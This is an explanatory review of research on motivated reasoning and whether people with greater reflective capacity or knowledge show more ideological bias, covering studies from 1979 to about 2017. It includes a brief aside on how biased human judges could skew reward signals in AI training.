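# Motivated reasoning and whether greater reflective capacity increases ideological bias

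## What motivated reasoning is and how reflective capacity is measured

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists have looked for it in judgments of capital punishment, gun control, climate change, veganism and video games. Few doubt that people rate evidence more favorably when it supports their side, but they disagree about whether careful thinkers do this more or less than others.

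People who disagree about whether stricter gun laws reduce crime may respond differently to the same study depending on how well they reason. Those who handle numbers well and readily doubt a first impression might read the study more accurately and end up nearer the truth, and perhaps nearer each other. Or they might find better arguments for the views they already held and end up further apart than people who reason less well.

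Researchers have reported conflicting evidence on whether greater reflective capacity increases bias. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists studies in which scientific reasoning skill and open-mindedness were associated with less motivated reasoning, studies in which people used their abilities to rationalize what they already thought, and recent work in which several personality traits made no difference. Some of this conflict probably arises because studies define and measure "reasons better" and "biased" in different ways.

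### Goals and prior beliefs

Most researchers start from the distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals that the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Someone can have both goals at once, and Hutmacher and colleagues follow the common usage in which "motivated reasoning" means the cases where the directional goal is stronger.

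Kunda argues that a directional goal affects what people remember and which rules they use to weigh evidence. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls her past successes more easily than her failures, and perhaps comes up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she would have recalled different things if she had a different goal. But she can keep her conclusion only if she can put together a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

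This limit is one reason greater reflective capacity might increase bias. If people can believe only what they can justify, those who are better at constructing justifications have more freedom to believe what they want. Whether they use that freedom is an empirical question. The bias might also lie in how much people think. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe it, people may accept a welcome finding with little thought and save their effort for criticizing an unwelcome one. In that case too, skill at criticizing studies could increase the bias.

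Accuracy goals can reduce bias, but they don't do so reliably. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In two of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. In one case where people had no side to defend, expecting to justify their predictions made those predictions worse, apparently because they thought harder and gave more weight to irrelevant details.

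A prior belief is what a person thought likely before seeing the new evidence, and it is easy to mistake for a wish. Someone may doubt an unwelcome study because they want it to be false or because they have read ten earlier studies that pointed the other way, and the two look the same to an observer. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. A conclusion is "congenial" if it suits the side a person is on and "uncongenial" if it does not. These terms leave open whether the person's response to the conclusion comes from desire or from prior belief.

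### Measuring reflective capacity

Reflective capacity is the ability and readiness to put effort into thinking and override a first impression. The idea relies on a distinction psychologists make between two kinds of thinking, System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and takes almost no effort. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives the example of recognizing your maths teacher as she walks into the room. System 2 is slow and needs concentration and learned rules. Frederick's example is finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator.

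Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), now the most familiar measure in the dispute, consists of three puzzles that each suggest a quick but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Frederick had good evidence that the tempting answer causes the errors. People who got the puzzle right had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, but no one had crossed out the right answer and written 10 cents. People also did far better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel, whose less convenient prices require more arithmetic but suggest no quick answer.

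The three-question Cognitive Reflection Test is hard. Of the 3,428 people who took it in Frederick's studies, most of them students, a third got nothing right and 17% got all three. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) found that only 13% of a sample of 1,750 American adults solved the bat-and-ball puzzle and that the average score was 0.65 out of 3. About 60% scored zero, so the test could not distinguish among them, and two right answers were enough to put a person in the top fifth. The difference between "high" and "low" reflection in a study of the general public may therefore be a couple of puzzles.

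Frederick described what the test measures as an "ability or disposition" to reflect, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it measures what people can do when they try or what they tend to do unprompted. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, found that skill at calculation explained the test's link to better decisions, and that a separate habit of checking one's intuitions added nothing to that explanation.

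The best answer to the criticism that the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is just a math test comes from Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team included Frederick, who created the CRT, and two psychologists who had made that criticism. They gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight ordinary math problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two were highly correlated (0.75), but the CRT predicted performance on trick questions with little or no math much better than the math problems did (a standardized coefficient of 0.46, against 0.12), and predicted numerical skill less well (0.22 against 0.51). The team then told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9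 out of 8, and the revised scores behaved more like scores on a math test. This fits the idea that the CRT partly measures whether people stop and check their answers without being told to.

So the CRT measures a mixture. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) describes other weaknesses: a three-item test is unreliable, many participants have seen the puzzles before, and the time people spend on an item correlates only weakly (0.18) with getting it right.

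Numeracy lies closer to the ability end. In a typical item from the *Multiple Choice General Numeracy Scale*, 1,000 people each buy one lottery ticket with a 1% chance of a $10 prize, and the test-taker estimates how many will win. The answer is 10, and the question isn't designed to suggest a wrong one. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues define numeracy more broadly, as mathematical ability together with a disposition to engage reflectively with quantitative information. This definition is related to their test, which draws its questions from a scale by the psychologist Joshua Weller and his colleagues. Two of that scale's questions come from the CRT, according to *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy*, so a numeracy score is partly a measure of reflection.

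Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and to revise them. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, so the scores reflect how people say one should think. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recommend a scale of 13 statements, including "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". People who strongly disagree with that statement get the most points for it.

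The wording of such a questionnaire matters a lot. Several older items asked about revising one's "beliefs", which religious people may well take to mean their faith, while secular people think of something easier to give up. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. A scale with this flaw is poorly suited to comparing political camps, and Stanovich and Toplak admit that, because they are secular, they took years to notice the flaw in their own scale.

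Stanovich and Toplak's earlier 30-item scale correlated with all 20 parts of a broad battery of rational-thinking tests, and in 17 of them it improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. But scores on such scales do not predict how well people avoid myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in a way that favors one's own opinions, even though the disposition they measure should guard against it. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that people find it much harder to step back from their convictions than from a puzzle's tempting answer. They add that people who show strong myside bias on one topic do not tend to show it on others, so the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. If so, no test of general thinking style will predict it well.

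### Accuracy, the congeniality effect and polarization

Studies of reflection and politics report three outcomes, which writers often confuse. Accuracy is how often people judge correctly. The congeniality effect is how much more often a person judges correctly or favorably when the conclusion is congenial, which is close to what Stanovich and Toplak call myside bias. Polarization is the distance between political groups' beliefs.

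Polarization is the least trustworthy guide to bias because it can grow even when everyone interprets the evidence correctly. Suppose one person gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and another gives it 10%. Both read a study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is true, and both apply the rules of probability correctly. The first person's estimate rises to 67% and the second's to 18%. Both now think the claim is more likely, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 48 percentage points.

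Accuracy and the congeniality effect can also vary independently. This table uses invented percentages to show how many people in each group read a study correctly. Half of the studies are congenial to the reader and half are uncongenial.

| Pattern | Low reflection: congenial / uncongenial | High reflection: congenial / uncongenial | Congeniality effect, low to high | Average accuracy, low to high |
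|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help | 60 / 40 | 80 / 60 | 20 to 20 points | 50 to 70 |
| Help only when congenial | 60 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 20 to 40 points | 50 to 60 |
| More help when uncongenial | 60 / 40 | 70 / 60 | 20 to 10 points | 50 to 65 |

Average accuracy rises in every row, so a researcher who finds only that reflective people get more answers right can't tell which row describes them.

The motivated-reflection hypothesis claims that the congeniality effect grows with reflective capacity, and it predicts that reflection helps only when the answer is congenial. Kahan's explanation is that one citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' trust over it. She therefore benefits from keeping her beliefs in line with her group's, which he calls identity-protective cognition, and effortful thinking helps her do it well. In an experiment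 with data on gun control, Kahan and colleagues reported greater division along group lines among the most numerate participants.

According to the rival lazy-thinking account, people err about politics mainly because they think too little. This account predicts that reflection improves accuracy on both sides, and either of the other two rows would fit that prediction.

Of the three, equal help is the easiest to misread. Reflective people in that row are better judges, getting 70% right against 50% for unreflective people, but they are no more even-handed, since the gap between congenial and uncongenial studies is still 20 points. Errors on uncongenial studies, which favor the reader's own side, make up 67% of reflective people's errors and 60% of unreflective people's. The share is higher for reflective people because they make fewer errors overall, and the proportional reduction is larger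 on congenial studies.

Something like this pattern turns up in real data. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked people to judge true and false statements, in one study about American politics and in another about COVID-19 vaccines. They analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from the readiness to say "true". If H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, F is the share of false statements that she calls true, and z converts a share into standard units, then:

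- sensitivity to truth: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold for accepting a statement: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Myside bias appears as a lower threshold for accepting congenial statements than uncongenial ones. In both studies, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and on actively open-minded thinking were better at telling true statements from false ones. Neither score was robustly related to myside bias.

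Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, used the same kind of analysis with 1,353 participants and fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians. Participants were much more inclined to believe statements that agreed with their politics. Higher CRT scores were associated with slightly better discernment and slightly more partisan bias, but both estimates (0.016 on the model's scale) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results offer weak support for any row of the table and don't rule out a small increase in bias.

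The difference between accuracy and even-handedness matters for training AI models. In mathematics or programming, a developer can often check a model's answer and turn the result into a reward, the score that training teaches the model to raise. Developers can't check in the same way whether a proposed gun law would reduce crime, or which of two essays argues the point better. One proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, is to base the reward on people's considered judgments, meaning those made with time, information and care, under conditions meant to favor accuracy. The reward is then only as impartial as the judges. If reflective judges resemble the equal-help row, choosing them over hasty ones produces more correct verdicts. But if all the reflective judges share a side, two in three of their remaining errors will favor it (three in five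 if four-fifths of the judges share it), and the model will learn from those errors too.

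## 1979 to 2011: early evidence that informed people defend their views better

The psychologists who began this research wanted to know whether people judge a study by its conclusion, and they did not measure reflective capacity. Researchers only later checked whether better-informed or more intelligent people do this more than others.

### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. They chose these 48 students from 151 Stanford undergraduates for their firm and consistent views, and varied which study used which research design so that neither conclusion always came with the better method.

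Each student read a card with the first study's result and reported any change of mind. The student then read a longer description of the study, including its method, some criticisms and the researchers' reply. After rating the study on scales from −8 to 8 and explaining the ratings in writing, the student again reported any change of mind, then repeated these steps with the other study. In a version of the materials that later researchers adapted, murder rates were higher in the death penalty state in eight of ten pairs of neighboring states. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The study's researchers replied that they had tried this and found the same pattern in seven of ten, which a reader could reasonably find either reassuring or weak.

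Both sides found the study that supported their own view more convincing. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and found a similar pattern. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
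| Study finding that the death penalty deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The 1979 experiment is better known for another claim, that mixed evidence polarizes people. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. But the students were estimating their own change of mind, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found the same polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate to an extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

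The study also had no comparison group, since all 48 students read the same mixture of reports. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger experiment that randomly varied how many reports on each side a person read. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each report supporting deterrence raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Both groups moved toward the evidence, though liberals' support for the death penalty itself hardly changed.

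In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides reported moving toward a study's result when they had seen only the result. They diverged after reading the method and the criticisms. This seems to bear on the role of skill, because the students may have needed material for an objection before they could resist the result. Kunda concluded from this that people accept unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it. But in the 2014 replication, the two sides reported diverging when they had seen only the result. Kunda's conclusion may still be right, but the death penalty experiments are weak support for it.

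### Criticizing a study and believing it

In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had men and women read an article warning that caffeine was dangerous for women. The article linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) describe as a precursor to breast cancer. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little.

Kunda tried to rule out the explanation that heavy coffee drinkers had different prior beliefs about caffeine, which is a problem in most experiments of this kind. Men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women, but the article did not threaten them, and men who drank a lot of coffee were no more doubtful of the article than men who drank little. Among women, heavy and light coffee drinkers also did not differ in their doubt when the article described the health risk as minor.

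Kunda also asked people how likely they were to get the disease. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that the heavy coffee drinkers moved their estimates substantially toward the article's conclusion. So although their complaints look like resistance to bad news, they still used the research to estimate their own risk.

Many later experiments measure only how people rate an argument or a study. If people can rate evidence poorly and still change their beliefs, these experiments may make them seem more closed to unwelcome evidence than they are. A change of belief can also make people seem more open than they are. The article gave heavy drinkers more reason than anyone else to revise their estimates of their own risk, so the fact that they did doesn't show that they revised them enough. To judge that, a researcher needs to know how much the evidence should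 have changed their minds.

In a later caffeine experiment, Kunda and a colleague looked at how participants criticized a study. Participants read that caffeine either worsened a serious disease, which was unwelcome to heavy caffeine drinkers, or slowed it, which was unwelcome to light ones. When asked about the study's methods, those who read the unwelcome version listed fewer strengths. Unlike the students in 1979, they had to come up with these points themselves. They still read carefully, rating the stronger parts of the method above the weaker ones, but they were also biased and gave lower ratings than other readers did.

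### Why skill might help people rationalize

Kunda's 1990 theory, that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it, explains both the criticism and its limits. She suggested that the wish may only determine which question people ask. People testing any idea tend to look for examples that fit it. Similarly, someone who hopes a study is wrong asks whether its method is faulty and then looks for flaws, and those she finds may well be real.

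An experiment that Kunda reviewed shows how people can use a rule of inference to support the side they are arguing for. A witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate the probability that it was. They usually rely on how trustworthy the witness is and ignore how common green cars are. If 15% of the cars are green and the witness identifies colors correctly 80% of the time, the witness would correctly report green in 12% of cases (0.15 × 0.80) and wrongly report it in 17% (0.85 × 0.20). The probability that the car was green is therefore 12/29, or 41%, far below the 80% that most people would guess. Participants who were told to answer as the lawyer for the company that owned the green cars did take the scarcity of green cars into account, which helped their client.

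The "lawyers" gave the better answer, so a motive can improve reasoning as well as distort it. Kunda cautioned that they might have been thinking harder in general rather than searching for a rule that suited them. But if people do search for such rules, those who know more of them have more to choose from. For example, someone who knows about sampling error can use it to dismiss a poll.

The same argument applies to effort. Kunda thought that a strong wish to be accurate could strengthen the pull of a preferred conclusion when someone has both goals, because the extra thinking produces better justifications. Psychologists commonly assumed that it would weaken the pull, but in 1990 no one had seriously tested the question. Her theory also allows for a weaker pull, since skilled reasoners are better able to notice when their own justifications fail.

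### What politically knowledgeable people do

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge proposed that knowledge gives people more material for defending their views. Their 2006 paper, *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reports two experiments on how students chose and judged arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The experiments had 126 and 136 participants from introductory political science courses and used arguments from real interest groups and parties. Taber and Lodge discouraged bias by repeatedly telling the students to be fair and warning them that they would have to explain the controversy to others.

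Taber and Lodge measured political sophistication with 17 factual questions, such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. They compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third.

In one task the students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source. Knowledgeable students chose sources on their own side 70–75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control, for example, opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association (the main American gun-rights group) or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Among the least knowledgeable third, attitudes did not reliably affect which sources students chose. This difference appeared on both issues in both experiments and is the most consistent result in the paper.

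In another task, all the students rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. In both experiments, prior attitudes on affirmative action predicted ratings among the most knowledgeable third of students but not among the least knowledgeable third. The results for gun control were less clear. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable (coefficients of 0.69 and 0.63), and in the second, the difference between levels of knowledge was only marginally significant. Each third had between 17 and 24 people, so no individual estimate deserves much weight.

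Knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes also spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their views than on arguments supporting them. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to write down their thoughts, the students wrote many more comments about the opposing arguments, nearly all of them hostile, and this imbalance was greater among knowledgeable students. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them, and Taber and Lodge added that more knowledgeable people do this more.

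They also measured attitudes before and after each task instead of relying on participants' own reports of change, as the 1979 experiment did. Knowledgeable students became more extreme, and their attitudes were about 27% further from the middle after they rated the arguments on affirmative action. But the least knowledgeable students also became more extreme after this task, and the knowledgeable group's shifts on gun control were significant only at the 10% level. Here too everyone saw arguments, so there was no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed without them.

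Taber and Lodge considered whether all this was sensible skepticism. A person who has thought hard about gun control has some reason to trust her conclusion over a lobby group's leaflet, and to look for the flaw in the leaflet. They accepted that attitudes should have some inertia, but they found it hard to defend people avoiding the other side's arguments altogether, or two camps moving further apart after reading the same material. They also rejected the idea that the less knowledgeable students were wiser. Those students held equally extreme attitudes but, in Taber and Lodge's view, lacked the means and the motivation to defend them.

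A quiz about Congress doesn't measure how well someone thinks, although these results are often cited as evidence that sophisticated thinkers are more biased. In *From political to democratic sophistication*, Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025) trace this confusion through the history of the term "political sophistication". In the 1960s political scientists used it to mean how well a person's political ideas fit together. Over the following decades they came to measure it mainly with factual questions, because these were easy to ask, but still described it as a way of thinking. Steinmetz and Asbrock found no standard measure. Even a study that included a Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) treated the puzzles as one component of sophistication, alongside political knowledge and interest.

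Steinmetz and Asbrock add that most of this research comes from the United States, where two hostile parties make it easy to judge an argument by its source, and that strength of party loyalty may explain the bias better than sophistication does. This is plausible because people who follow politics closely know more about it and probably care more about who wins, and Taber and Lodge could not assign students different levels of knowledge. But Steinmetz and Asbrock go too far in concluding that the bias comes from what people know and not from how they think, since a study that measures only knowledge cannot rule out an effect of thinking. The findings on knowledge are a good reason to test reflective capacity directly, but they give little indication of what the result would be.

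### Intelligence and myside bias

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2007) tested whether people on different sides of a question differed less in their judgments when they had greater general ability. In two experiments with 1,484 university students, they found very little evidence of this across eight comparisons. Thinking dispositions such as open-mindedness also made little difference.

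Stanovich and West's *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) reported seven more studies in which many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included myside bias and the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. A review, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), extended the conclusion to several ways of measuring myside bias. In one task, people list arguments for and against a position. They usually list more for their own side, but Stanovich and colleagues report that the size of the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability.

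This third position differs from both the motivated-reflection hypothesis and the lazy-thinking account. If it is right, intelligent people are as biased as others, which is the equal-help pattern. An intelligence test would then help identify people who reason well about neutral problems, but not people who are fair to the other side.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the general claim that more intelligent people are better at rationalizing. If skill at constructing arguments caused the bias, more able students should have produced more one-sided lists. The finding is easier to reconcile with Taber and Lodge's results, because knowing a lot about gun control is different from being intelligent. People who know a topic well have specific objections to draw on and tend to have a long-standing commitment to one side, while an intelligent person with no interest in the topic has neither.

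The 2007 experiments tested university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, so any relationship between ability and bias was harder to detect. Intelligence is also only one part of reflective capacity. Still, by 2011 the evidence that ability makes little difference was stronger than Taber and Lodge's evidence that it matters, because the 2007 experiments had 1,484 participants and Taber and Lodge's comparisons had a few dozen.

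### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered an explanation of why intelligence might give so little protection against bias toward one's own side. Psychologists generally treat reasoning as a means of improving one's own beliefs, and on that view the bias is a defect. Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make.

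The theory starts from the fact that people depend on what others tell them and can be misled by it. Listeners need to avoid being deceived without rejecting everything they hear, which would keep them from learning from others. Arguments help because a listener who does not trust a speaker can still check the speaker's reasons. Speakers therefore need to find good reasons for what they want others to accept, and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad.

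Producing and evaluating arguments call for different standards. Someone trying to persuade has no use for arguments against her own position, and she doesn't need to perfect her case in advance because she can improve the weak points when her listener objects to them. So people put little effort into criticizing their own arguments. They are stricter with other people's because accepting a bad argument could harm them. On this account, bias toward one's own side is a normal feature of producing arguments, and there is no reason to expect intelligent people to be free of it.

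The effect of reflection should therefore depend on whether people reason alone or with someone who disagrees. A person thinking alone collects reasons for what she already believes, meets no objections and becomes more confident. In a discussion between people who disagree, each side examines the other's weak arguments more strictly, so the better arguments should tend to win. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) summarized the prediction that unchallenged people settle for the conclusion that comes most easily, which is often wrong, while in groups better arguments prevail over time. A group whose members agree from the start would offer little such correction. Research on deliberating groups has since tested the claim about discussion.

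Some of the evidence Kunda had reviewed fits the first half of this prediction. Asking people for reasons supporting their answers to general knowledge questions did not change their confidence, presumably because they had already thought of such reasons. Asking for reasons against their answers made them less confident, which suggests that people look for objections only when asked.

There is also evidence that people can judge arguments against their interests strictly but fairly. In a series of experiments, students read arguments for policies they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. Students whom the policy would affect were harder to persuade with weak arguments than other students were, but easier to persuade with strong ones. This suggests that they weren't using their reasoning only to defend themselves. Kunda noted that they may still have underrated the strong arguments, since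 most of the experiments had no comparison group that welcomed the policy.

Taber and Lodge's results show where the mechanism could fail. Their students were strict with arguments from the other side and lenient with those from their own, although they had written neither. A listener who checks only unwelcome arguments can still be misled by allies. Exchanging arguments can also correct people only if they encounter the other side, and the most knowledgeable students tended to avoid opposing arguments when they had the choice.

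It also does not follow that reflection alone must entrench people's views. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who studies reasoning, replied to Mercier and Sperber in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011). He accepted that reasoning may have evolved for argument but said that people have since come to use it for other things too, including reflective thought and important decisions.

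A follow-up to the death penalty experiment supports him. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and a colleague told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves what they would have thought of each study if the same method had produced the opposite result. According to Kunda, that instruction eliminated the bias. These participants had no opponent to correct them, but they were asking themselves a question that an opponent might have asked.

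## 2012 to 2017: experiments in which the most able reasoners were the most divided

By 2012, most of the evidence on skill and bias came from quizzes about politics and tests of general intelligence. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and various colleagues then ran a survey and two experiments that measured numeracy and cognitive reflection. In all three, they reported that the highest scorers disagreed most along political or cultural lines, although in one experiment this happened in only one of two conditions.

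### Wider gaps among people who know more

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults to test two predictions of a common explanation for the American argument over climate change, which is that the public knows too little science and relies on quick impressions. If that explanation is right, people who know more science and are better with numbers should worry more about climate change, and political opponents with those skills should disagree less about it.

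Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 numerical problems, including two from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The researchers combined the science and number scores into one scale.

The researchers grouped people by cultural values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept marked differences in social rank and want government to leave people alone, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective provision. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

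People who knew more science were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), as were more numerate people (−0.09), which narrowly contradicts the first prediction. As scores on the combined scale rose, egalitarian communitarians became slightly more worried (0.08) and hierarchical individualists slightly less (−0.12), so the gap between them widened, contrary to the second prediction.

People with low scores were already deeply divided by their values, and the regression estimates imply that the gap was only about a fifth larger among people one standard deviation above the average score than among those one standard deviation below it. When the model let the effect of values vary with skill, it explained 31% of the variation in risk ratings, up from 30%.

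The survey also covered nuclear power, where the gap grew by about 70% over the same range. But both groups worried less about nuclear power as their scores rose. The gap widened because hierarchical individualists' worry fell faster, so the widening is weak evidence of bias.

Other surveys found similar patterns on more topics. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analyzed answers from 2006 and 2010 to the General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. They used three measures of education: highest qualification, science courses taken at school and college, and score on a science quiz. On stem cell research and human evolution, liberals and conservatives were further apart among better-educated people by all three measures. On the Big Bang and climate change, this was true for two of the three measures,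 though the climate result came from only 141 people.

Drummond and Fischhoff found no such widening on genetically modified foods and nanotechnology. Both topics were controversial, but neither had become a dispute between left and right. This suggests that education doesn't make people more partisan about science in general, and that the effect depends on the topic. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two such topics.

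Drummond and Fischhoff could not tell why the gaps widened. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe. They may also be more likely to know which views their party or church expects them to hold. Or their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge, which would lead them to more extreme positions. Earlier studies had found wider gaps among people who merely thought they knew a lot about climate change, and skill at defending beliefs doesn't easily explain that.

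The survey questions on evolution and the Big Bang were also ambiguous, because they did not let people separate what scientists believe from what they believe themselves. A religious person who understood either theory might still have rejected it, and the survey would have recorded only the rejection.

More educated people can be both more accurate and more divided. *Understanding factual belief polarization* describes earlier research in which highly educated people were less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though their views on the climate were the most closely related to political ideology. The surveys therefore count against the hope that better science education alone would bring the two sides together, but they can't show that education or numeracy damages judgment.

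### Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition

In Kahan's theory, people keep their beliefs in line with their group's because one person's view of climate change has no effect on the climate but can lead those around her to stop trusting her. Kahan and colleagues give the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose coworkers might shun him if he said he was anxious about the climate. An English professor in Boston could expect similar treatment if she told colleagues the scientific consensus was a hoax.

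Kahan thinks this reasoning is unconscious. He also considers it rational in a limited sense, because it serves the person's own interests. But if everyone reasons this way, voters are slow to agree on facts they all need, and no individual has much reason to stop.

The theory applies only to the few factual questions on which people's answers signal which group they belong to. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether pasteurization makes milk safer. On questions like these, Kahan expects better reasoners to use their skills to get closer to the truth.

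Kahan and colleagues argue that skill makes people more loyal to their side when the evidence is hard to follow. A person doesn't need statistics to find out what her friends think about guns, and they accept that people with modest skills can conform without difficulty. A skilled person has the same incentive to conform as her friends, but she is more likely to notice that a technical finding reflects badly on their side, and better able to find a reason to dismiss it. She can also find support for their side in data that most of her friends couldn't interpret.

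The theory therefore predicts that skilled and unskilled partisans will differ most when the political meaning of the evidence takes effort to work out. Kahan designed both of his experiments around evidence of that kind.

The argument from incentives explains why the refinery worker would keep quiet about his worries, but not why he would stop worrying. It also doesn't explain why anyone would protect a reputation in an anonymous online survey. Kahan's assumption that the process is unconscious might explain this, since an unconscious habit could continue when no one is watching, but the assumption needs evidence of its own. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental testing.

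### The experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test

In July 2012, 1,750 American adults took the CRT, and Kahan then asked them how good a test it was. He told all of them that psychologists believed it measured how reflective and open-minded a person is. A control group heard nothing more. He told a second group that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had scored higher than people who reject it, which would imply that climate skeptics are less open-minded. A third group heard the reverse, that skeptics had scored higher.

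Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the test was good evidence of someone's open-mindedness. Because the three groups had taken the same test, any difference between their ratings came from what Kahan had told them about other people's scores.

In the control group, left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave the same average rating, 3.0. When Kahan told participants that climate believers scored higher, the left's average rose to 3.5 and the right's fell to 2.4. When he told them that skeptics scored higher, the left's average fell to 2.6 and the right's was 3.1. Ratings differed between these two conditions by similar amounts among liberal Democrats (0.86 points) and conservative Republicans (0.75 points), which counts against the idea that this kind of bias is mainly a conservative trait. Scores on the reflection test had almost no relationship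 with political outlook, and Republicans did slightly better than Democrats.

Kahan then looked at whether people with higher CRT scores were more partisan in their ratings. He compared participants who answered two CRT questions correctly with those who answered none correctly. For each score, he estimated how likely partisans on each side were to call the test valid, and how much the two sides differed.

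Greater reflection went with greater bias in one condition, but not clearly in the other. Among people who had heard that skeptics scored higher, the gap between partisans was 28 percentage points larger for high scorers than for low scorers (±19 points; all margins of error given here are at the 95% level). Among people who had heard that believers scored higher, the gap was 8 points larger for high scorers (±11), which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

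Kahan had not predicted this split but offered an explanation. Americans often hear that climate skeptics are closed-minded and seldom hear that about people who accept climate change. The text was also dense. Low scorers may have misread the unfamiliar message or given up on it, while high scorers saw what it implied about their side and reacted.

His estimates fit this well. Low scorers hardly divided by party over the unfamiliar message, which was difficult, while high scorers divided over it about as sharply as the average participant did over the familiar, easy one. The high scorers were thus not unusually partisan.

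If the explanation is correct, the experiment supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. Reflective people showed more bias where they were more likely to understand what was at stake, but the result gives little reason to expect them to be more biased when everyone understands the evidence. Kahan's theory allows for this because it holds that skill matters most when evidence is obscure. However, he thought of the explanation after seeing the data and did not test it separately.

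Short accounts of the study tend to omit that bias increased with scores in only one condition. Kahan did not mention this in *Motivated system 2 reasoning*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post from the day of publication, in which he wrote that the bias was highest among people with the highest scores. He and his colleagues also left it out when they summarized the study in their 2017 paper.

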